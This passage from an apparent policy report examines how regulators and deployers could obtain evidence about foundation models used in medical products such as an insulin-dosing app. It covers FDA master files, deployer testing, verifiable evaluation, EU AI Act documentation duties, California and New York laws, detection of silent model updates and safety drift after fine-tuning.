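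EFPIA argues that the restriction on biologics is out of date, because manufacturers now understand their processes better and have better tests. It also notes that companies have rarely used the European master file for vaccine antigens since it was introduced in 2005. EFPIA thinks this is probably because the holder and the applicant must be the same company, so the file cannot protect a supplier's secrets. If that is right, a master file without confidentiality may attract few suppliers.

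However, EFPIA concedes the other side's main point, that a license holder that cannot see the closed part cannot take the same degree of responsibility for its medicine. But it believes the usual quality agreements between the two companies are sufficient. These contracts assign responsibilities and should let the applicant assess any change that might affect its use of the file.

A quality agreement sets out who is responsible for preventing faults, but it does not let the license holder look for faults itself. EFPIA's case studies are hypothetical, so they illustrate why shared files would be convenient but do not show that sharing them would be safe. EFPIA's argument from better testing is harder to apply to foundation models because the FDA has doubts about how much of their behavior tests can cover.

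### Testing the finished product instead

A deployer may not need the supplier's secrets if it can show that the finished product works, and the FDA's discussion paper would have the deployer test this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers, supports such testing in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber asked the FDA to focus on the particular tasks a device performs under its intended conditions of use. Such tests would identify where the device is reliable, where it is not, what remains uncertain, and what safeguards it needs. The Chamber opposed broad claims that a device is "competent" because they could suggest general or humanlike ability.

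One good reason to give evidence about the model less weight is that the insulin app's answers also depend on the deployer's instructions to the model, the patient records it retrieves and any fixed rules that limit the dose. A model may do well on a general medical exam but badly in the app. If the app never lets the model calculate a dose, even a mediocre one may be safe. The deployer also owns its test results, and it can repeat the tests, explain them to a hospital and defend them in court without the developer's help.

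Testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the deployer runs 3,000 independent test conversations that resemble real use, and the app never gives a dangerous answer. The deployer can then be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below one in 1,000 conversations. If patients have a million conversations with the app each year, there could still be up to 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in a million with the same confidence, the deployer would need about three million clean tests.

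The calculation also assumes that the deployer has chosen the right conversations. Routine tests of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, missed an impurity because they were not designed to detect it. A developer that has seen its model fail in many other products could tell the deployer which kinds of conversations to check.

Even a well-chosen test needs a standard for passing. Lenz noted that the FDA's paper does not explain how to set the design requirements from which a deployer would derive its acceptance criteria. She thought this question should arguably come before any discussion of how to assess the devices.

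Benchmark contamination is easier for the deployer to solve alone, by writing new test cases. Innolitics notes that the FDA also lists saturation and unrepresentative questions as weaknesses of public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when most models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. New cases can help with these too. But a deployer that rents a model has to send its test questions to the developer's servers, so it also needs a promise that the developer will not train on them.

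Testing a device today cannot reveal a change that the developer plans to make next month. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test nightly would be enough to catch a cloud company changing a model without notice. Nightly testing could catch a large change within a day, though patients might use the altered device before then. It could miss a change that affected only situations the test doesn't cover.

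Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, argues that monitoring after sale is generally better than large studies before sale, because a study measures only one version of a model on one group of patients. The FDA may be slow to accept this. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to let such monitoring make up for uncertainty before sale, though its guidance allows it.

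Testing the finished product is therefore essential, but the deployer still needs information from the developer. It most needs to know about failures too rare for it to find and changes it cannot predict. This information is much narrower than the full account of training that the biologics rule would suggest.

### Contracts, system cards and verifiable tests

A deployer can get this information most directly through a confidentiality contract. The developer could describe known failures, promise to keep a version available for a fixed period, and give notice before changing it. The deployer could read the evidence, ask questions and sue if the developer broke its promises. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA raises contractual arrangements and technical controls as ways to deal with updates to outside models.

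Contracts work best for large customers. A developer may have little reason to negotiate with a startup that brings in a few thousand dollars a month. The developer also takes a risk each time it shares a secret, since any recipient might leak it or become a competitor. But a contract can be combined with a master file. The developer could tell the deployer about failures and updates under a confidentiality contract and send the details of its training data only to the FDA.

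Public system cards give small companies the same information as large ones, free and without negotiation. Outside researchers can also read them and may notice errors that a deployer would miss. But a developer will not put trade secrets in a public document, and it chooses which results to publish. The low scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggest that voluntary publication leaves large gaps, especially on training data. A card written for every customer may also contain little about a particular use, such as insulin dosing.

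Contracts and system cards usually require the deployer to trust the developer's account of its own tests. Verifiable evaluation is a technical way to reduce the need for that trust. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights (the numbers that training produces). Any change to the weights would give a different code, but nobody can work out the weights from the code. The developer then runs an agreed test and supplies proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the results.

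One purely mathematical kind of proof, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it, such as the model's weights. The deployer can check the proof without trusting the developer's hardware. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so this method is more practical for a small model or a short test than for thousands of long conversations with a large model.

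The other kind relies on hardware. The developer runs the test in a protected part of a chip that outsiders, including the machine's operator, should not be able to read or alter. The chip signs a record of which software and model it ran. This adds much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the deployer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip's design.

Either method could also help the deployer detect unannounced updates. If the developer supplied proof of the model's fingerprint while the insulin app was in use, the deployer could detect a change in the weights even if the app's answers still looked normal. The deployer would not learn whether the new version was safer, and it would need other checks to detect changes to filters or instructions outside the weights.

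The proof also covers only the test the developer ran. A developer could run twenty tests and prove only the best result, so the two companies would need to agree on the test beforehand. They would also need to choose questions that were not in the model's training data, because otherwise the score would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

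## The case for direct duties on model developers

A model developer can refuse a contract, leave a subject out of its system card and decline to submit a voluntary master file. Some people think the developer should instead be required to give evidence about its model directly to a regulator, whether or not any deployer asks for it.

A direct duty would make a developer bear the consequences of its own silence. With a master file, the maker of an insulin app could fail to win approval because a company thousands of times its size ignored a letter from the FDA. If the developer had a legal duty to provide the evidence, the regulator could fine it for not doing so. The regulator could also learn about the model before anyone submitted an application.

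### An early proposal to approve models before sale

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) made an early version of this argument. The institute, a British research organization that studies how AI and data affect society, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see what regulators of foundation models could learn from the FDA. The report compared the models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, which includes pacemakers. It concluded that foundation models are at least as complex as these devices, are more novel, and may pose equally severe risks. One reason was that a fault in one model could spread to all the products that depend on it.

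Under the institute's proposal, developers would notify regulators of large training runs and document their models and datasets. A developer would need approval before selling a model, and outside auditors would check its evidence. Existing agencies would separately decide whether to allow high-risk uses. For the insulin app, a model regulator would approve the underlying model, and the FDA would still have to approve the app. Developers and deployers would both report incidents, including near misses.

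The proposal does not depend on making secrets public. The institute suggested in a footnote that training data documentation could in theory stay confidential once a legal system for that existed. The bigger difference from a master file is that the regulator would judge the model itself, as well as the riskier products built on it.

The institute acknowledged several weaknesses. High compliance costs could drive out smaller developers and help large ones. The FDA mostly assesses products for narrow uses, so its methods might miss unexpected abilities in a general-purpose model. Regulators might also rely too heavily on industry for expertise. The institute wanted AI regulators to have at least as much funding as regulators in fields such as aviation, and noted that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

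The paper does not specifically address AI in medicine. It also relies on interviews and an analogy with devices, so it gives reasons to try an approval gate but little evidence that one would catch a model's faults.

Since 2023, lawmakers have been more willing to require documents and incident reports than approval. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to document their models or report on them. None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model.

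### What health care providers asked the FDA to do

After the FDA's comment period closed in October 2026, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups were lobbying the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argued that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. A doctor whose patient uses the insulin app cannot run thousands of test conversations or find out what changed in last week's update.

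The American Hospital Association had made a related request in a letter to the FDA the previous December. It asked for risk-based standards for measuring and evaluating AI devices after deployment, and wanted them to apply to both vendors and developers (AHA, 2025).

These requests give limited support for direct duties on model developers, because in medical AI "developer" often means the company that makes the device, which may not have trained a model. If the FDA held the maker of the insulin app fully responsible, doctors would get much of what they asked for, and the model developer would have no new duties. The groups' reasoning still supports some direct duties, though. If responsibility should fall on whoever is best equipped to evaluate a tool, the model developer should be responsible for faults that only it can find.

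ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also called for manufacturer accountability. But *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group urged the FDA to regulate devices by their clinical function and risk rather than by the underlying generative AI. That position is hard to reconcile with requiring approval for models, because a general-purpose model has no clinical function until someone builds a product with it.

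### The two sets of documents in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to a compulsory master file. Under the Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model (the deployer in FDA matters) is a "downstream provider", and "deployer" means the organization that uses the finished product, such as a hospital.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the current text of Article 53. The article requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The developer must keep it up to date and hand it over on request.

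The second set is for companies that want to build on the model. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of the two sets. Both annexes require the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, license, and the type and origin of its training data. Only Annex XI, for regulators, requires the developer to state how much data it used, how it obtained the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It also requires the reasoning behind the main design choices and the computing power used in training. For the most powerful models, it adds a detailed account of evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

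The split resembles the open and closed parts of a European drug file. The maker of the insulin app would learn where the training data came from, which most American deployers do not. But Annex XII does not specifically mention known errors, or test results for different patient groups. If the model tended to confuse units of insulin, the deployer could argue that this was a limitation it had a right to understand. The developer could answer that the details were a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects. The Act lets a downstream company complain to the AI Office if it thinks a developer has broken the rules.

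Developers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses "systemic risk" under the Act. If a deployer builds on a small open model, there may therefore be no documentation for a regulator to request.

Article 53 applies the confidentiality rule in Article 78 to everything regulators obtain. Officials must protect trade secrets, request only information they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The FDA, by contrast, keeps a master file on hand for the next application. In Europe, the developer normally keeps the documents until an authority asks for them. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep a copy for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

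### Model reports for the most powerful models

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission publishes a list of the models it puts in this class. Their developers must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

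The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The report covers the model's behavior, the developer's tests and safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong.

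A model report is therefore close to a safety case for the model. It would still give reviewers of the insulin app little help with dosing, because the code focuses on risks such as weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Some developers may not write one. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, although the Act still requires companies that haven't signed to show by other means that they comply.

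The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In between, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and entered into force three days later (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). It left the two sets of documents in Article 53 essentially unchanged but postponed the Act's duties on high-risk products. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, these duties now begin on August 2, 2028. Model developers must therefore give deployers documents about three years before many deployers have to follow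 the rules those documents are meant to help them meet.

### How a national authority can get model information

Article 75 gives national authorities a way to obtain evidence that a model developer refuses to share. Suppose a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, is investigating the insulin app under the high-risk rules. The app's maker cannot explain why the model confuses units, and the model developer will not answer questions.

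The national authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. If it still cannot finish its investigation, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which can enforce access. The AI Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant to whether the app breaks the rules within 30 days, and the national authority must keep that information confidential.

Like a letter of authorization, Article 75 lets officials judging one company's product see another company's evidence. But only the authority can start the process, and it does so when an investigation has stalled. The app's maker cannot use the article to support its own case.

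The procedure also does not help notified bodies, the organizations that governments designate to assess products in Europe. They review most higher-risk medical devices before sale, but Article 53 does not name them among those who can request a developer's documents, and Article 75 opens its 30-day procedure only to market surveillance authorities. A notified body reviewing the insulin app would have to rely on what the deployer received or what the developer agreed to share.

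The 2026 amendment brought model and product supervision together for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for these systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that this responsibility covers an organization that uses such a system only if it also supplies the system or belongs to the same undertaking.

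For these systems, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, and can inspect its premises. If the company refuses, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income. Where the Act requires an outside assessment before sale, the office is also responsible for that assessment, which notified bodies carry out on its behalf. The office can therefore oversee the evidence on both the model and the product, but only when both come from the same company. Deployers that rent their model from another company need a master file most, but they get no benefit from this arrangement.

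### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

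Some of what developers file is confidential. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies.

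A developer can also redact trade secrets from what it publishes. It must describe the kind of information it removed, if it can do so without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to the California law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

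Neither state designed its law for products like the insulin app. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An app that gave bad doses to separate patients over a year could harm far more than 50 people without any of those cases meeting the definition. The EU's much broader definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person.

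### Federal access before release

The US government has instead sought to use the models themselves. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

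Events that summer made the framework look less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Government testers with access to a model can look for faults that the developer missed or left out of its documents. But a deployer can cite only results that someone has written down and agreed to share. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

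### What a deployer could cite

The table compares these regimes from the point of view of a deployer that needs evidence about its supplier's model.

| Regime | Who files | What they provide | Who can read it | Can a deployer cite it in its own case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documents for regulators | Developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Training, testing and evaluation details, on request | AI Office and national authorities | No |
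| EU AI Act, documents for downstream companies | The same developers | Capabilities, limitations, data sources and technical details for integration | Companies building on the model | Yes, subject to any confidentiality terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A model report on severe risks | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Only a published summary |
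| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those with high revenue | Public frameworks and model reports; confidential risk summaries and incident reports | The public; state emergency officials for the confidential filings | Only the public documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Public safety frameworks; incident reports | The public; state officials for incident reports | Only the public documents |
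| US pre-release framework | Developers that take part | Access to the model | Federal government | No |

Only the EU's documents for downstream companies give a deployer nonpublic evidence to use in its own case, and the deployer can already read those documents. No regime has a procedure for a deployer to cite evidence that is kept secret from it.

A file number would be the easiest part of a master file to add. The European Commission already publishes a list of models with systemic risk, and it could give each model report a number tied to an exact version of the model. A reviewer could then check that the insulin app ran the same version the developer had tested. California could do the same with its model reports. The federal government would first have to turn its test results into a document.

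Letters of authorization would probably require changes to the law. In Europe, a developer would need a way to tell the AI Office to share a particular model report with the notified body reviewing a particular product, and the notified body would need a right to receive it. California can already send incident reports to federal agencies, possibly including the FDA, but the state decides whether to send them, and the deployer has no way to ask it to do so as part of an application.

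Finding a body to review the deployer's case may be the hardest part. California's emergency officials and New York's financial regulator do not assess medical devices. The FDA does, but none of these laws requires a developer to send the FDA anything. Outside fields such as medicine, a deployer may not need permission before it sells a product. A company that built a tutoring app for children would generally have no American agency to review its safety case, so the model's developer would have no agency to send a letter of authorization to.

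### The risks of delay and false reassurance

Compulsory duties also have costs. In its October 2026 comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that an overly strict or lax framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Pennic reported that ATA Action, in its own comments, asked the FDA to compare an AI device with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In some rural and low-income areas, that may mean waiting many months or getting no care at all. If the insulin app were safer than having nobody to ask, holding it back would harm some patients.

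This argument is much stronger against requiring approval than against requiring filing. Neither the EU code nor California makes a developer wait for a response to its report before releasing a model. A developer that follows the EU code can send in its model report on the day of release, and California lets a developer publish its report when it releases the model.

Requiring approval could delay safety improvements as well as new products. If a regulator had to approve each new version, a deployer might have to keep using a model with a known fault while the corrected one waited for review. Deployers could also suffer from decisions unrelated to their products. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 lasted 19 days, and any company that had built a product on one of them would have had to find a substitute or do without. The government caused the withdrawal through export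 controls rather than a review of safety evidence, so its length is little indication of how long a normal review would take.

Filing still costs money, and lawmakers have tried to limit the burden by applying the strictest duties only to large models or large companies. The Chamber criticized a similar feature of the FDA's risk grid, warning that a small difference in how the agency classified a device could lead to very different requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. Thresholds based on computing power also fit medical risk poorly. They may exclude a small model that calculates insulin doses but include a much larger one that only writes appointment reminders.

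Approval could also mislead people about what a regulator had established. If an agency approved a model after checking it for weapons risks, a hospital might reasonably assume the model was safe for medical advice. But the agency would have no evidence about insulin dosing, or about uses that deployers had not yet thought of. The FDA's proposed file for foundation models would avoid this, at least formally, because it would not count as approval of the model.

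The Ada Lovelace Institute's second gate would partly address this problem, because a sector regulator would still have to approve the risky use. The first approval would then need a narrow meaning, such as a finding that the developer had dealt with certain catastrophic risks, but companies would still have a strong incentive to advertise it as broader.

A law could instead require developers to file evidence without anyone approving it. That would avoid most of the delay and much of the false reassurance, but lawmakers would have to decide what the evidence should cover. A requirement that every developer report on insulin dosing, for example, would apply even to developers that forbid medical use of their models. A narrower duty could begin only when a developer agreed to supply a company making a regulated product. The developer would then have to file evidence relevant to that kind of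 product and sign a letter for that company. Developers could still avoid the duty by refusing to sell to medical device makers, who would then have fewer models to choose from.

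## Whether an AI model is enough like a drug ingredient

A file on a model, whether voluntary or required by law, is useful only if it describes the model that ends up in the product. This condition is fairly easy to meet for drug ingredients. A tablet maker has a specification for the ingredient, tests each delivery against it, and can expect the ingredient to stay the same until the supplier gives notice of a change. Most ingredients also go into a limited range of products. AI models differ on all of these points, but how much depends on whether the deployer downloads the model or rents it.

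### What a specification would state

A tablet maker can check an ingredient against its specification by testing a small sample, because a well-mixed batch is much the same throughout. A model's behavior is not uniform in this way. Correct answers to 500 questions about missed doses are good evidence that the insulin app handles that topic well, but weak evidence that it handles questions about patients who have just started taking steroids.

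A specification for a model could still identify the exact version, its settings, and the developer's own instructions and filters. It could also state how the model behaves, such as how often it gets unit conversions wrong on a named test, with a margin of error.

According to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), deployers currently get nothing like this for hosted models. The paper proposes that deployers write their own. A deployer would set a pass mark for each kind of risk, run every test several times, and refuse any update that fell short. Separate pass marks matter because a new version could get better at conversation and worse at arithmetic, and still have a higher average score.

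Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. On one model, a database function passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspected a silent change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could have been chance. They also chose their pass marks by intuition. The trial shows that a deployer can write such a specification, but gives little evidence of how many dangerous faults it would catch.

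The specification would also need to include settings that seem to have little to do with safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, in this case medical advice. He varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, then tested whether the models complied with harmful requests, accepted human oversight, and turned down resources they did not need.

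One model, Llama 3.1 8B, behaved worse as the share of harmful advice grew. The other, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved no differently from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. A change appeared only at 90 percent. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A deployer that tested its app with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, could no longer rely on its test results.

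### Checking the model on receipt

A deployer that downloads a model can check its identity more exactly than a tablet maker can check an ingredient. It calculates the cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and compares it with the one in the file. A deployer that rents a model cannot do this because it cannot see the weights. Signed records from protected hardware could verify the model's identity instead, but Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that using them at commercial scale would require much engineering and a system for managing the signing keys that does not yet exist for AI.

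Some deployers can use a cheaper check that needs no special hardware. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some hosts give customers the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these numbers. To compare two periods, they averaged each token's log probability in each period and calculated

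S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods. The numbers vary a little even if nobody changes the model. To allow for this, the researchers pooled the samples, split them at random many times, and recalculated S for each split. If very few random splits give a value as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

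In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra test. However, only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large gateway supplied the numbers the method needs. (An endpoint is an address through which customers reach a hosted model.) The method also does not show what changed or whether the change matters. The insulin app's maker could rerun its dosing tests whenever the method detected a change.

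### How much hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues also used the method on 189 real endpoints from 10 companies, checking them hourly for more than four months. They flagged only large jumps and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four companies about some of the earlier changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

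Ristea and Mavroudis studied the codes that OpenAI returned with its models' answers, which were meant to identify the system that produced each answer. Between March and May 2026, they sent 69,600 identical requests to six model names. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to fix the version, but requests to each of these four still returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

A new code does not prove that the model behaves differently, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes cover. Chauvin and colleagues tracked one dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change, while the later study counted 129 codes for that version in two months. The periods differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, but many codes may reflect server or software changes that barely affect the answers. The dated versions may therefore be fairly stable in practice, although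 a deployer cannot confirm this from the codes.

Model names without a date can hide much larger changes. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how OpenAI's models responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They compared their October 2025 results with an August run that used the same 14 opening messages. In August, the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI intended this endpoint to follow the current version of ChatGPT, so some change was expected, but a deployer that built on it would have had a very different product after two months without changing anything itself.

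### What the deployer adds

An ingredient can also behave differently depending on what a drug maker does with it, which is why FDA reviewers assess a drug file for a particular use. A model's behavior depends more heavily on how deployers use it, and they use models for many more purposes. The insulin app's answers depend on how the deployer sets it up and how a patient phrases a question. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier research in which phrasing alone changed clinical models' performance by 8 to 50 percent.

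Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the interface for software developers, although OpenAI presented both as the same model. The researchers could not see what caused the difference, but a chat interface can add its own instructions and filters. If a developer tested its model only in its own chat product, the results in its file might not apply to a deployer's app.

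### What a change notice would require

The holder of a drug or device file is expected to tell its customers before it changes the product. A model developer could make the same promise, but the promise would need more detail.

The file would first need a version identifier that changes whenever the developer edits the model's weights, standing instructions or safety filters, since any of these edits can change the model's behavior. The identifier could not reasonably cover every server, because hosts have to replace hardware.

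Deployers would also need advance notice and continued access to the old version. Suppose the insulin app's maker needs six weeks to rerun its tests and have clinicians grade the answers. If the developer gives 30 days' notice and then removes the old version, the maker must either use a model it hasn't finished testing for about two weeks or take the app offline. Both versions should therefore be available for at least as long as the tests take, plus any time the FDA needs to authorize the change.

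The developer should keep an archived copy for longer, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened after a patient is harmed. Otherwise, it may be unclear which version was involved, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe in the case of xAI's Grok. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had deployed to fix the problem.

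Deciding which changes require notice is harder. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists candidates such as fine-tuning, new system instructions and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing. Even a different chip or a routing error can alter the answers. Chauvin and colleagues think companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. But if a developer sent notices for every new server configuration, deployers would soon stop reading them.

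A workable rule might require the developer to give notice of every change to the weights, standing instructions or filters. For other changes, the developer would run an agreed set of tests and give notice if the results changed by more than the model's normal variation. Kaplan measures that variation by sampling an unchanged model twice and comparing the results.

The rule would need exceptions. A developer that discovers an easy way to make its model give dangerous medical advice should fix the problem immediately and tell deployers the same day. Accidents also come without warning, so deployers need their own monitoring to catch them. Chishti and colleagues cite an August 2025 case in which bugs at Anthropic affected Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors in up to 16 percent of requests.

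### Planning for changes in advance

The FDA has not decided how device makers should handle changes that a developer makes to its AI model. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering controls ranging from recording the change in the device maker's quality system to requiring FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

One option is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker describes changes in advance. Hall Render explains that the device's original test results could serve as the baseline, and the maker would repeat the tests after each change. The FDA acknowledges that makers may have difficulty fully describing changes to generative AI in advance.

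This is especially difficult for a deployer that rents its model, because it does not know what the developer will do next. Its plan could instead describe how it will respond to the developer's changes. The insulin app's plan might allow a move to the next version of the same model if that version passed specified dosing tests, and require the maker to keep the old version if the new one failed. The maker should compare each new version's results with the original version's as well as the previous version's. Otherwise, several small declines, each within the allowed margin, could add up to a dangerous one.

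A master file could support such a plan by letting the developer tell the FDA confidentially what kinds of updates it expected to make and how it would test them. Reviewers could then judge whether the deployer's tests were adequate for those updates. However, the plan would fail if the developer could withdraw the old version at any time, so the FDA would have good reason to ask for a commitment to keep that version available before accepting the plan.

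### Open-weight models

In one way, models with released weights are the most like drug ingredients, because a deployer that runs its own copy can keep the same version for years and no supplier can alter it.

Finding a holder for the file is difficult. The original developer may have lost interest in the model, closed down, or never known that a medical company was using it. The holder has to sign letters of authorization and answer the FDA's questions, and should pass on newly discovered faults, which can appear long after the weights have stopped changing. Another company could test the model and file the results, but it could not supply the training records. A developer could make this easier by filing those records when it releases the model and naming a successor to maintain the file.

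Many deployers rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which can also change the models without announcing it. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models. A host might run a quantized or modified copy under the original name. The FDA's idea allows for files from platforms as well as developers, so the host could file information on how it runs the model, and the deployer could cite that alongside the developer's file on training.

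### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is a harder case because the deployer changes the model that the file describes. A tablet maker that grinds an ingredient more finely still has the same substance. Fine-tuning is more like putting the ingredient through another chemical reaction, after which the supplier's test results may no longer apply.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It found large changes in safety even after benign fine-tuning, and a model could improve on one safety test while getting worse on another.

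Some medical comparisons show a clear decline in safety after fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of medical safety tests in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The average safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. Safety can also decline when the training data is harmless. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained small chat models on 5,000 pairs of customer-service messages about bookings. The share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused dropped from 42.6 percent to single digits.

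Other results are less worrying. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from, using harmful instructions to a simulated hospital robot, and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions, and that automated graders judged those answers unreliably. Changing the test or the grader could reverse a conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

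These studies mostly cover open models, many of them small, so the effects on the largest hosted models may differ. Even so, the disagreement over whether safety usually gets better or worse is a reason for the FDA not to rely on the original model's safety scores. The deployer would have to test again after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing such changes, is likewise based on the assumption that whoever fine-tuned the model is best placed to measure the result.

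A developer could not do this for everyone anyway. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labeled derivatives of four small open models. The file could still describe how the developer trained the original model, and the deployer would add its own training data, methods and test results.

### Which evidence carries over

The value of a shared file depends on how much of its evidence still holds when a different company uses the model for a different purpose.

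| Evidence | Does it carry over to another product? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Yes | Nothing a deployer does later can change what the original model learned from |
| Security of the weights and servers | Yes, if the developer runs the model | Every customer relies on the same protections, but a different host has its own |
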